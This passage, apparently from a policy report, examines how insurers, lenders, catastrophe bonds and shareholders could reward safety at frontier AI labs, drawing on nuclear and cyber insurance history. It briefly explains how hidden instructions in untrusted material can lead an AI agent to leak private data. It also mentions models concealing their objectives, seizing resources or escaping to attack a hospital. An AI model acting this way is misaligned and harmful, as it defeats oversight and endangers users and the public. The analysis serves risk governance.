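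No public evidence yet shows that certified companies suffer fewer losses, and it may take years to collect. If 2% of uncertified companies have a serious claim each year and certification halves that rate, researchers would need to follow about 2,300 certified and 2,300 uncertified companies for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to account for the likelihood that careful companies are the ones seeking certification, the same additionality problem that affects other rewards.

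Test scores are a weak substitute for claims data. A benchmark can show that a model gives false answers 2% of the time, but an insurer needs to know what those answers will cost. A false answer in a draft advertisement may cost nothing, while one about a drug dose could kill someone. Scores also depend on which attacks the testers thought of. Even if a filter blocks 95% of known attacks, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting through at least once.

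For some risks, an insurer would do better to require a design change. If an agent can read private data, receives material from untrusted sources and can send messages out, an attacker could steal the data by hiding instructions in that material. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and the reliable defence is to remove one of the three abilities. An auditor can check whether a company has done so without estimating probabilities. But according to Leung and colleagues, current products do not appear to price this risk directly, so a company that redesigned its agent might get no discount.

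These policies could reward frontier labs indirectly. If an insurer charged agent companies less for building on a model with a better safety record, the lab behind that model would gain customers, much as it would under Arbel's proposed tax credit. But insurers would need comparable loss data for each model, and those data would mostly cover routine accidents. A lab whose released models caused few such accidents could still be careless with dangerous models it had not released.

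### Proposals for catastrophic cover

Trout has suggested requiring labs to buy insurance, since the market is unlikely to offer them enough cover unprompted. The mandate would apply only to catastrophic risks, where insurance is most likely to have a net regulatory effect. It would encourage the creation of a specialised insurer or a mutual. A lab could not meet the requirement through a captive (an insurer the lab owns) that covers nobody else. Such a captive moves money within the company and brings in no outsider with a reason to check the lab's safety.

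An insurance mandate could make the discount worth more than the assumed cost of an audit. If each lab had to buy $10 billion of cover at 6% to 10% of the maximum payout, it would pay between $600 million and $1 billion a year, and a 20% discount would save it $120 million to $200 million. Even with the discount, the lab would be worse off than without the mandate. The saving would also be well below the $550 million in profit that a 60-day delay might cost.

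*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, September 2026) develops the mutual option. Frontier companies would put their own money at risk in a shared insurer, which would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Dattani, Trout and Kvist doubt that lawsuits can do this job, because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. Their favourite precedent is the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752. According to Trout and colleagues, it encouraged brick construction and spread fire-prevention practices through a crowded wooden city.

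Competitors can insure themselves through a shared mutual, as many of the largest American law firms do (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). But a mutual of frontier labs would have very few members. Suppose five labs each owned a fifth of a mutual that paid for a $10 billion accident. The lab that caused it would lose $2 billion instead of $10 billion, which would weaken its incentive to be careful. Each of the others would also lose $2 billion, so the members would have a strong reason to inspect one another beforehand. The labs' engineers would probably make better inspectors than an insurance company's staff, but they might be lenient with rivals who would soon be inspecting them.

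AIUC is the start-up to which Trout, Kvist and Dattani all have ties, and it could gain business from either proposal.

CSIS proposes four government measures, which are aimed more at businesses that use AI than at the labs:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology would build a database of AI incidents, modelled on the system through which American aviation workers report safety problems.
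- State insurance regulators would set up a working group with the federal government before the current exclusions become standard.
- Congress would prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses that private insurers cannot absorb, borrowing from the American system for nuclear accidents, but would introduce it in stages.
- Governments would license independent verification organizations and speed up work on the standards they check.

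The database is the cheapest of these and should probably come first, since insurers need its data for all the others. It would help least with catastrophes, which are too rare to produce useful data, although reports of near misses might show which safeguards fail. Verification would let insurers see what they are covering. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that verification organizations have no money at stake in accurate ratings, and that compulsory liability insurance would create a party that does. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to reject a lenient verifier's certificate.

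### Whether labs and insurers would take part

A fair criticism of compulsory cover is that nobody knows what to charge. If the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss could be anywhere from 0.1% to 2%, the expected yearly cost is between $10 million and $200 million. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, replies that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and should do the same for the most severe AI risks. This is a good answer to the claim that insurers cannot produce a price without a history of disasters. It is less helpful for rewarding safety, because an insurer must know how much a safeguard reduces the risk before it can set a discount. Until then, it could refuse to cover any lab that lacks basic safeguards, which takes less precision than setting discounts.

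A separate problem is that the insurance industry could not pay for a trillion-dollar accident at any price. An insurer that would lose $10 billion in any large disaster still has a reason to prevent a trillion-dollar one, but no reason to spend more than its own expected loss. If the yearly chance of such a disaster were 1%, the insurer would expect to lose $100 million a year and the public $10 billion. A federal backstop would compensate more victims, but unless the labs paid for it, it would leave the insurer's incentive just as small and relieve the labs of part of the cost.

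The richest labs may prefer to insure themselves. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its share offering (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), so it could survive a $10 billion judgment, although it also had about $800 billion in computing commitments. If the yearly chance of that judgment is 1%, the expected cost is $100 million a year, a small fraction of the $600 million to $1 billion premium. A lab would have little financial reason to buy the cover voluntarily unless it thought the danger was much greater.

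Self-insurance avoids the moral hazard of ordinary cover because a lab that bears its own risk still has a reason to be careful. But it lacks an outsider who inspects the lab and can refuse to cover it, which Trout's mandate would provide by law. Without a mandate, the lab's shareholders have the most to lose from a careless decision, followed by its lenders, who could ask for safety measures as a condition of funding.

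## What lenders and shareholders have rewarded

Some lenders charge a company more if it misses a goal unrelated to its ability to repay, usually an environmental one. No frontier lab is known to have borrowed on terms tied to safety goals, so debt tied to environmental goals is the closest tested case. Shareholders could also reward a careful lab by paying more for its shares, and Anthropic's record share sale in November 2026 gave them a chance to do so.

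### Interest tied to a target

A company that issues a sustainability-linked bond sets a target, such as a cut in its greenhouse gas emissions, and a date for meeting it. An outside firm checks the result. If the company misses the target, the bond's interest rate rises, usually by 0.25 percentage points, until the bond matures. Sustainability-linked loans work similarly, but many banks also lower the rate for good results, and the adjustments are usually smaller.

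A frontier lab could borrow $10 billion for seven years and promise to pass an independent test of its weight security by the end of the fourth year. If it failed, the usual penalty, a quarter-point increase in the interest rate, would cost it $75 million over the remaining three years. If the work needed to pass cost $100 million, failing would be cheaper. The increase would have to be at least a third of a percentage point to make the work worthwhile.

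Enel, the Italian electricity company that issued the first such bond in 2019, promised to cut its emissions to 148 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour by the end of 2023, but only got down to 160. Missing the target raised the interest rate by 0.25 percentage points on roughly €11 billion of bonds, which cost Enel about €27 million a year, or 0.4% of its 2023 profit of €6.5 billion. Enel blamed the Italian government's emergency measures to burn more coal after Russia cut gas supplies. It still paid bondholders the extra interest, as the contract required, but a penalty that small is very unlikely to have determined how Enel ran its power stations.

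Many borrowers can make the penalty even smaller. In *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (2022), the World Bank economists ul Haq and Doumbia identify two ways. A borrower can set the target date close to the bond's maturity, so that a ten-year bond with a target in year nine carries the higher rate for only one year. It can also keep the right to repay the bond early and so avoid the higher rate altogether.

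Kölbel and Lambillon, in *Who Pays for Sustainability?* (2022), compared sustainability-linked bonds with ordinary bonds and found that borrowers paid about 0.29 percentage points less interest on the linked ones. For most borrowers, the saving was larger than the maximum penalty for missing their targets. On a ten-year, $1 billion bond, that discount would save $29 million, while a 0.25-point penalty in the last three years would cost $7.5 million, so a borrower that did nothing to meet its target would still be $21.5 million better off. The discount may have been smaller, since Feldhütter, Halskov and Krebbers, in *Pricing of Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (2024), put the value of the label at only 0.01 to 0.02 points. They also inferred from bond prices that investors expected most borrowers to hit their targets, so the targets were probably not very demanding.

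There is little evidence that companies improved after taking out linked loans. *ESG Lending* (Kim, Kumar, Lee and Oh, 2022) tracked borrowers' environmental and social scores, which got worse among those that disclosed little about the loan terms and stayed roughly the same among those that disclosed more. The scores are crude and the companies chose to take these loans, so the study cannot show that the loans caused the decline. But a lender that wanted to improve AI safety would have to avoid rewarding labs that did not improve. It could charge a lab the ordinary rate at first and lower it only after each passed audit.

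The lenders closest to frontier labs may not want safety conditions in their loans. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of the company's shares in November. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes describes similar arrangements across the industry, including Nvidia's backing for debt that pays for OpenAI's data centres. A bank that lends to a lab mainly wants its money back, but a chip supplier also profits from every order and would lose sales if a safety condition slowed the lab down.

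### Bonds that pay out after a disaster

Insurers use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for frontier labs. A lab would set up a separate legal entity, which would sell the bond to hedge funds and similar investors and hold their money in safe assets. The lab would pay the investors a yearly coupon, much like an insurance premium. The investors would get their money back when the bond matured unless a disaster occurred first, in which case some or all of it would go towards the damage.

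The contract would have to define a disaster, and the proposal considers three kinds of trigger:

- A court award against the lab is an accurate trigger but a slow one, so victims could wait years for money.
- A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, allows quick payment but may not match the harm done.
- A threshold for total AI losses across the industry avoids disputes over blame, but a careful lab's investors could lose money because of a rival's accident.

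How much a safety bond pays out depends on what triggers it. OpenAI's 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, cost OpenAI an estimated $7 million to clean up (Hawthorne, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1*), and Hugging Face did not sue. A bond triggered by unauthorised access might have paid out hundreds of millions of dollars, while one triggered by a court award would have paid nothing. AI Frontiers suggests combining the two, so that a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court ruling releases it. This would secure the money early, but victims would still have to wait for the ruling.

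The proposal assumes that investors expect to lose 2% of their money a year and demand a coupon that covers this loss plus four to six times as much again for taking on a risk they understand poorly. This puts the coupon between 10% and 14%. An independent "Catastrophic Risk Index" would rate each lab's safeguards, and a lab with a worse rating would pay a surcharge on the coupon. The proposal does not specify how large the surcharge would be for a given rating.

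The investors' caution could make the reward unusually large. With a multiple of five, an expected loss of 2% gives a coupon of 12%. If a safety measure halved the expected loss to 1%, the coupon would fall to 6%. On $1 billion of cover, the lab would save $60 million a year, while expected payouts would fall by only $10 million. But investors would cut the coupon this much only if they believed a better score meant fewer disasters, and nobody has the data to show that.

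The market would also start small. AI Frontiers assumes that five labs would each pay about $10 million a year, enough to support $350 million to $500 million of cover in total. A lab with $100 million of cover would save $6 million a year by halving its expected loss. It would need about $1.7 billion of cover before the yearly saving paid for the $100 million audit assumed earlier. The proposal suggests the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, especially if regulators required labs to take part. Even at $5 billion, five equal participants would have $1 billion of cover each, which is still less than the $1.7 billion needed.

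An AI disaster would probably also drive down technology shares, so investors could lose on both the bond and their other holdings. AI Frontiers suggests that they could protect themselves by betting against those shares, but investors who did this would have less to lose from a disaster and so less reason to care whether the lab was safe. The proposal also argues that a lack of buyers at a plausible price would be a useful warning that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But buyers might instead stay away because they distrusted the index or feared years of argument over the trigger.

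### Faster permission to sell securities

American law already gives some companies faster access to investors. Normally, a company that wants to sell new shares or bonds to the public files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and may have to wait while the staff review it. A "well-known seasoned issuer" can file a general registration that takes effect automatically, then sell securities when market conditions are good. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, such a company needs at least $700 million of shares held by outside investors or $1 billion of registered non-convertible debt. It also needs a year of public reporting, so Anthropic could not qualify until late 2027.

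A company convicted of certain crimes, or subject to certain court orders for securities fraud, becomes an "ineligible issuer" and loses the status for three years. In principle, Congress could add serious breaches of a verified safety commitment to these grounds, or let a lab that passed an audit skip the one-year wait.

The SEC may soon make the second of these rewards widely available. In May 2026, it proposed replacing the status with new categories based on stock exchange listing. Newly public companies of any size could then use the short registration form immediately after going public, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Discusses SEC’s Proposed Registered Offering Reform* (2026). The comment period closed on 27 July (White & Case, 2026). If the SEC adopts the proposal, a lab will not need a safety audit to avoid the wait. The threat of losing access would remain, because ineligible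 issuers would still be barred from the short form, according to Foley & Lardner.

That threat has not always been credible, because the SEC can waive the penalty and did so for several large banks after serious misconduct. In 2014 Kara Stein, then an SEC commissioner, objected that some firms had become "too big to bar". A regulator might be just as reluctant to restrict a lab whose shares millions of people hold through their pensions.

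Raising money quickly may also be worth little to a rich lab. Suppose a lab wants $20 billion for chips that would earn it five percentage points a year more than the money costs. A 30-day delay in raising the money would cost it about $82 million. But if the lab already had $20 billion in the bank, it could buy the chips at once and raise the money a month later, losing almost nothing.

### What Anthropic told its investors

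In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in frontier AI. Two months later the company made the largest initial public offering on record, selling 980 million shares at $83 each for about $81 billion. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale, according to Zinner.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) counts about 94 pages of risks in a prospectus of roughly 300 pages. The prospectus warned that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that Anthropic might become less able to measure how well its models are aligned as the models got better at concealing their objectives.

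Anthropic promised less in the filing about what it would do. Mowshowitz, who read it closely, concluded that the company would let outside evaluators work inside it but would not adopt the rest of its plan for slowing development unless the whole industry did. An investor who read the prospectus this way had little reason to subtract the cost of a slowdown from the share price. The offering is therefore weak evidence of how investors would treat a lab that had promised to slow down alone.

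Anthropic's structure gives safety some legal weight. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's lasting benefit. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* that Anthropic filed in October 2026 also describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four of seven. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and according to Mowshowitz, they can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

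An outsider can check who appoints the directors, but not how those directors would vote on releasing a dangerous model, or whether they would get to vote at all. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who has the final say over such a release. OpenAI is more explicit, because an agreement with California's attorney general lets a safety committee of its non-profit parent halt a release. Anthropic's trust is therefore a less precise safety commitment than it looks. Experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) likewise said that the filing left the company wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

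### Whether anyone put a price on safety

Financial commentators mostly treated the structure as a drawback. In *Anthropic*, written for Morningstar, Hawthorne (2026) warns that public benefit status may limit shareholder returns and that the voting arrangements restrict the company's eligibility for some major stock indexes. Funds that track those indexes would not buy the shares, which could lower demand. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might discount the stock for its public benefit duty. A scholar quoted by Fortune (2026) thought that if OpenAI's structure hurt its valuation in its own offering, the company might ask state attorneys general to loosen the agreement that protects its mission. In that case, investors would have weakened a safety commitment instead of rewarding it.

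Analysts disagreed about whether safety measures help or hurt the business. Morningstar's main report on Anthropic, *Chasing New Frontiers* (Khan, 2026), lists "safety alignment training" among the assets that protect the company from competitors, but gives it no separate value. Hawthorne notes that holding back a model reduces the risk of an accident, but counts holding it back as a risk for investors because the company gives up revenue and lets rivals catch up. Rolfes told Morningstar that a model acting outside its instructions could lead to lawsuits, stricter regulation and lost trust, but told investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slowed product releases.

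The closest thing to a price for governance comes from *Anthropic*, a June PitchBook note (Rolfes, 2026). It scored AI companies out of ten for business quality, with "governance optionality" making up 20% of the score. Anthropic got 8.0 for governance and 8.2 overall, so its $965 billion valuation works out to $117.7 billion per point. Rolfes thought the governance score could fall to 5.5 once the prospectus appeared, which would lower the overall score by half a point and, at the same rate, the valuation by $59 billion.

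The value per governance point is not really a price for safety. The governance score reflects how simple a company's structure is and how much power its shareholders have, so a trust that could stop a dangerous release might lower it. The value per point is also only a ratio, and it ranged from $13.9 billion to $177.5 billion across the five companies Rolfes scored. OpenAI had the highest value per point despite a quality score of only 4.8, so investors were paying for something the score did not measure.

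### Why one offering settles little

Growth probably explains most of Anthropic's valuation. Its annualised revenue rose from $1 billion in late 2024 to $47 billion in late May 2026, by Rolfes's figures. *Why Morningstar Thinks Anthropic Is Worth $1.7 Trillion* (Khan, 2026) values the company at $500 billion in its pessimistic case and just over $3 trillion in its optimistic one. The gap comes almost entirely from how fast businesses adopt AI and how much of that market Anthropic wins.

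A gap that wide could easily hide a meaningful reward for safety. In a simple valuation formula, a company is worth C/(r − g), where C is next year's cash flow, r is the return shareholders demand and g is long-term growth. Rolfes uses 12% for r and 3% for g. If investors trusted a lab's safety commitments enough to accept 11.75%, its value would rise by 2.9%, or about $49 billion for a company worth $1.7 trillion. A lab raising $117 billion could then get about $3.3 billion more for the same number of shares, enough to pay for the assumed audit for 33 years. The formula is crude for a company growing this fast, but it suggests that shareholders could offer a far larger reward than insurers or most lenders.

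It would be hard to tell whether shareholders had rewarded Anthropic's safety commitments. Its shares rose 17% on their first day of trading and fell about 8% on the second, so a 2.9% effect would be impossible to detect in the opening price. Researchers can now study how the shares respond to safety announcements, but if the price typically moves 4% a day for unrelated reasons, they would need about 125 similar announcements for an 80% chance of detecting a 1% effect.

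The history before the offering is no more conclusive. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, reports that the risk-management group SaferAI cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later, and that the company's valuation has risen by more than $900 billion since the first cut. Anthropic also raised $30 billion in the month it weakened its promise to pause. Investors did not require a good safety score before paying more. But they might have paid even more for a safer company with the same revenue, and there was no such company to compare it with.

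### Whether frontier labs are short of capital

Anthropic held $131 billion before its offering and now has nearly $250 billion. An interest rate discount of a quarter point on another $10 billion of debt would save it $25 million a year, about 0.01% of what it holds. At the moment, it would have no financial reason to accept an expensive safety condition in return.

This could change, because Anthropic has computing commitments of about $800 billion. Even if it spent all its cash on them, it would need another $550 billion from revenue or new investors. That is about eight years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter, before any other costs. If growth slowed, lenders could ask for much more, and Anthropic would be under more pressure to cut its safety budget. A loan agreed now, with safety conditions that last several years, could therefore be more useful than its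 small discount suggests.

Smaller developers need outside money more, so cheaper capital would probably influence them more strongly. But a programme that mainly attracted companies far behind the frontier would do little about the most dangerous models.

For the largest labs, chips may be scarcer than money. According to Hawthorne, Anthropic states in its prospectus that it has asked its cloud suppliers for more computing power than they were willing to provide. A supplier that offered earlier delivery to labs with verified safeguards might therefore have more influence than a bank. However, more than three-fifths of Anthropic's computing commitments are with companies that build rival models, and those companies would have a reason to find fault with its safeguards.

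## How insurers shaped safety in nuclear power and cybersecurity

Insurers have tried to make dangerous industries safer for much longer than lenders have. Supporters of insuring frontier labs usually cite American nuclear power, where the insurers' own engineers inspect the plants. Sceptics cite cybersecurity, where insurers sold cover for about two decades but did little to make their clients harder to hack.

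### Who pays for a nuclear accident

In the 1950s, electricity companies largely refused to build nuclear plants because they could not get affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to buy insurance, made them the ones legally responsible for an accident, and limited how much they could owe. The limit has since risen to just over $16 billion per accident, according to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

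According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, private insurance on the damaged site would pay the first $500 million. If that ran out, every operator in the country would owe up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this second layer could raise about $15 billion, and a 5% surcharge could add another $750 million. Operators would owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide whether to provide more help.

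If an accident caused $10 billion of damage, the operators would have to pay $9.5 billion of it, or $100 million per reactor. A company with 20 reactors would owe $2 billion even if the accident happened at another company's plant. If the damage reached $100 billion, insurers and operators would together pay about $16 billion, and victims or taxpayers would bear the other $84 billion.

The shared layer of coverage gives operators a reason to worry about one another's safety, but it does not reward the careful ones. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that all large reactors would be charged equally, so a well-run plant would owe as much as a badly run one. Any reward for safety therefore has to come from the private insurance.

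### Inspectors, a mutual and a peer-review institute

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies, sells all the private cover in the first layer. Its engineers visit the plants, recommend changes and collect the information ANI needs to set prices, according to its *Engineering for Safety*. Trout explains that ANI uses these inspections to give each plant an "Engineering Rating Factor", which can add a surcharge to the plant's premium.

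The surcharge alone cannot be much of an incentive. The average site paid about $1.5 million for this cover in 2025, so a 20% difference in price would come to $300,000 a year. At an assumed $40 per megawatt-hour, a large reactor earns that in less than eight hours. ANI has leverage mainly because the law requires operators to have cover and there is no rival pool to buy it from.

A second insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), covers the plants themselves. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, the NRC worried that operators might not be able to afford to clean up such an accident. It now requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site. Only NEIL provides this insurance, and it is a mutual, owned by the operators it insures, so they pay for damage to one another's reactors.

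Operators also inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A panel set up by President Jimmy Carter recommended creating it after the Three Mile Island accident, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The plants fund INPO, which sent teams of experienced operators to every site. Membership is voluntary in theory, but Devanney, who writes a newsletter on nuclear power, says a plant that stayed out would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If so, insurers give plants a reason to follow INPO's advice that they would not have with an ordinary trade association.

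### How much of the improvement came from insurance

Critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen by more than 90%, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's trade body, NEI, instead attributes two decades of improvement to the operators' safety culture, the NRC, INPO and a shift in regulation towards the largest risks. Its summary does not mention insurers. NEI has reasons to favour its members, but no obvious reason to understate the role of insurers, since its members own one.

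The best evidence in the insurers' favour is that they seem able to tell safe plants from dangerous ones. ANI's rating factor correlates with the NRC's reports and with a safety index that INPO usually keeps private. Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power*, also finds that premiums are related to key measures of safety. But this relationship would appear even if premiums had no effect on behaviour, because a competent insurer charges a dangerous plant more. ANI also keeps in touch with the NRC and INPO, so their assessments may agree partly because they share information.

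Insurers were also good at estimating the overall danger. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once every 400 years of reactor operation. The government's main report had estimated once every 20,000 years. For a country with 100 reactors, that is the difference between an accident every four years and one every 200 years. A later review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. This weakens the claim that insurers cannot price a danger without a long record of losses, though it does not show that they prevented any accidents.

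INPO was created four years after shared liability began, which suggests that other pressures mattered more. Devanney argues that operators created it because Three Mile Island made them realise, belatedly, that they were one another's insurers. That may be right, but operators never had to pay into the shared layer for the accident. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million of private cover then available. Public anger and the prospect of harsher regulation are at least as plausible as causes.

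To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare plants with the same regulator and the same public but different insurance. No such plants exist in the United States, where every plant deals with the NRC, ANI, NEIL and INPO at once. A weaker test would check whether plants whose surcharges ANI raised then improved more than plants that the NRC had criticised just as severely. No one has run this test, so the insurers' share of the improvement in safety is unknown. The nuclear record does show that insurers can competently inspect and price a catastrophic risk and support a good peer-review system.

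People who have tried to copy the arrangement did not expect private oversight to be enough on its own. When a White House commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would supplement strong federal regulation.

### Why cyber insurers did so little

Cyber insurance grew out of a 2002 California law that made companies tell people when hackers had stolen their personal information. Those people could then sue, and companies bought insurance against the lawsuits. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market. It hoped insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and offer discounts to companies that installed them, as fire insurers had done for buildings.

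The discounts were never large, according to Schwarcz and Wolff's *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025). They report that insurers relied on long questionnaires instead of technical inspections. A company might truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, but have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. An attacker could get in through any one of them.

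Most cyber insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry because applicants' answers revealed little about their real risk. Suppose two retailers of the same size each pay $50,000 a year, and one of them spends $500,000 on better security. If its premium stays at $50,000, the insurer has not rewarded the spending and has signalled that it does not matter.

Competition discouraged insurers from sending in their own experts. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes pressure from brokers and clients to keep assessments light, since a client who disliked an intrusive inspection could buy from another insurer. In 2022, Schwarcz and another legal scholar, Kenneth Abraham, had made a broader case against relying on insurers. One of their arguments, as Trout summarises it, is that an insurer that pays to make a client safer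 may lose that client to a rival, which can offer a lower price because the risk has fallen. Sceptics also point out that much of what insurers do to control their clients only offsets moral hazard.

Lawyers made it harder to learn from cyberattacks. In 2015 the average company that suffered a breach spent $1.07 million on legal costs, compared with $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach. Insurers therefore had good reason to bring in lawyers early, but the lawyers had an incentive to keep damaging facts out of writing. Some did not want anyone to record which defences had been in place, in case a plaintiff obtained the report. Trout adds that in some cases they prevented outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that had been hacked. Insurers thus lost the information they needed to work out which defences to reward.

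Data were also scarce because companies did not have to report most kinds of attack, and because attackers changed their methods as defences improved. Congress did not pass a broad reporting law for critical infrastructure until 2022, ten years after the meeting at Homeland Security. Schwarcz and Wolff blame part of this delay on the expectation that insurers would collect the data themselves.

Cyber insurance was still a good business. In 2017 the NotPetya attack alone cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of the premiums they collected that year. Insurers could misjudge individual clients and still profit, as long as they charged enough in total and excluded the worst disasters. A profitable market for AI insurance would therefore not prove that insurers were making AI safer.

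### What changed after the ransomware losses

In 2019 and 2020 insurers faced a surge of claims over ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. They doubled or tripled many clients' premiums in response. Trout attributes the losses largely to the pandemic, when employees began working from home on badly protected equipment. Schwarcz and Wolff say claims were already rising in 2019, and if so, the pandemic cannot be the whole explanation. Both accounts agree that insurers did not foresee the surge.

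Insurers have since become more demanding. According to Trout, they now scan clients' systems continuously for weaknesses, with help from cloud companies that can already see much of what insurers need to know. They have also agreed to require certain defences, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors each computer for intruders. This answers part of the sceptics' case, because it shows that insurers can settle on lasting requirements even when attackers keep adapting.

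The industry's overall figures don't show whether the requirements reduced claims. If an insurer that collects $100 million in premiums and pays $70 million in claims doubles its prices, and claims stay the same, it pays out only 35% of its premiums, although nobody is more secure. Trout reports that both premiums and the share paid out later returned to about their levels before the pandemic. In the example, premiums would fall back to $100 million and claims would drop to $35 million, which looks more like real progress. But excluding more kinds of loss would produce the same result, and cyber policies do contain extensive exclusions.

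A convincing study would also have to account for self-selection by careful companies, as research on car insurance has done. Trout cites a study by Jin and Vasserman of American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than those who didn't volunteer, and they became 30% safer while monitored. A comparable cybersecurity study would track companies before and after an insurer imposed its requirements, and compare them with similar companies whose insurers had not yet done so.

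### Which of the two frontier labs resemble

According to Trout, even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be good at reducing losses. ANI is about as specialised as an insurer can be, so it is more useful to ask whether the conditions that let it reduce losses also exist at frontier labs.

| Condition | Nuclear plants | Cyber insurance clients | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|
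| Number to inspect | 95 reactors | Many thousands of companies | A handful |
| Must pay for one another's accidents | Yes | No | No |
| Insurer's access | Regular inspections | Mostly questionnaires, now also scans | Whatever the lab agrees to |
| Victims must prove carelessness | No, after a serious accident | Usually | Usually |
| Pace of technical change | Slow | Fast | Very fast |

The small number of labs is an advantage, because insurers told Trout that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention, and an insurer with five such clients could get to know each of them well. The market for insuring the thousands of businesses that use AI agents is much more like the cyber market. Trout and colleagues warn that insurers are already repeating old mistakes with these businesses. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's thought their clients managed AI risk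 adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

However, the labs compete directly with one another. American nuclear operators in 1979 mostly sold electricity in their own regions, so an engineer could show a visiting colleague how to prevent an accident without losing customers. An engineer from one frontier lab who inspected another could learn trade secrets worth billions. An AI mutual would probably have to employ its own inspectors and pay them enough to keep them from joining the labs.

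AI labs have less reason than nuclear operators to fear one another's accidents, because no law makes them share the cost, although Friedman's proposal would. They may also have less reason to fear their own accidents. A meltdown destroys the operator's reactor, but a model that escapes and attacks a hospital leaves the lab's computers intact. A disaster could still turn the public against the whole industry, as happened with nuclear power, but each lab would prefer that its rivals pay to prevent one.

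Access is easier to fix. With access, an insurer could in one respect learn more about an AI model than about a reactor, because testers can attack a copy of the model thousands of times, while they can't melt down a reactor to see how it fails. But a rich lab can insure itself and refuse inspections, which is why Trout wants a mandate.

A legislature could also address the lawyers' role by adopting strict liability, which Trout prefers and which already applies to serious nuclear accidents. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers could, without any new law, require a structured technical report before settling a major claim.

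AI changes much faster than nuclear power, and no law can slow it enough to remove that difference. A reactor runs for decades, so most of what an inspector learns this year will still be true next year. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold during a one-year policy, so an insurer that inspected a lab in January would be covering quite different systems by December.

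Some safeguards would become outdated more slowly than the models. Multi-factor authentication has lasted because stolen passwords remain useful to attackers even as their other methods change. For a frontier lab, the equivalents might be a rule that two people must approve any copying of model weights, complete records of what its AI agents do, and a regularly tested way to shut those agents down. An insurer could check these safeguards every month without judging how dangerous the newest model is, but the safeguards would not protect anyone from a model that the lab deliberately released and that turned out to be unsafe.

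## Statistical studies of voluntary programmes in other industries

The nuclear record has no comparison group, but other industries have run voluntary safety and environmental programmes. Researchers and government auditors have compared some members of these programmes with non-members, or checked whether members kept their promises.

| Programme | Main reward | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
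| Responsible Care, before 2005 | Better reputation | Firms assessed themselves | No faster cut in pollution, but probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care, from 2005 | The same | Outside audit | No detectable further effect |
| Performance Track | Official praise, fewer inspections | Mostly self-reports | 2 of 30 members met all their goals |
| Voluntary Protection Programs | No routine inspections | Official visit every few years | Effect unknown |
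| ISO 14001 | Better reputation | Outside audit | Better legal compliance, mixed results on pollution |
| State cybersecurity safe harbours | A defence in some lawsuits | A court, after a breach | Effect unknown |

### Separating the programme from the firms that join it

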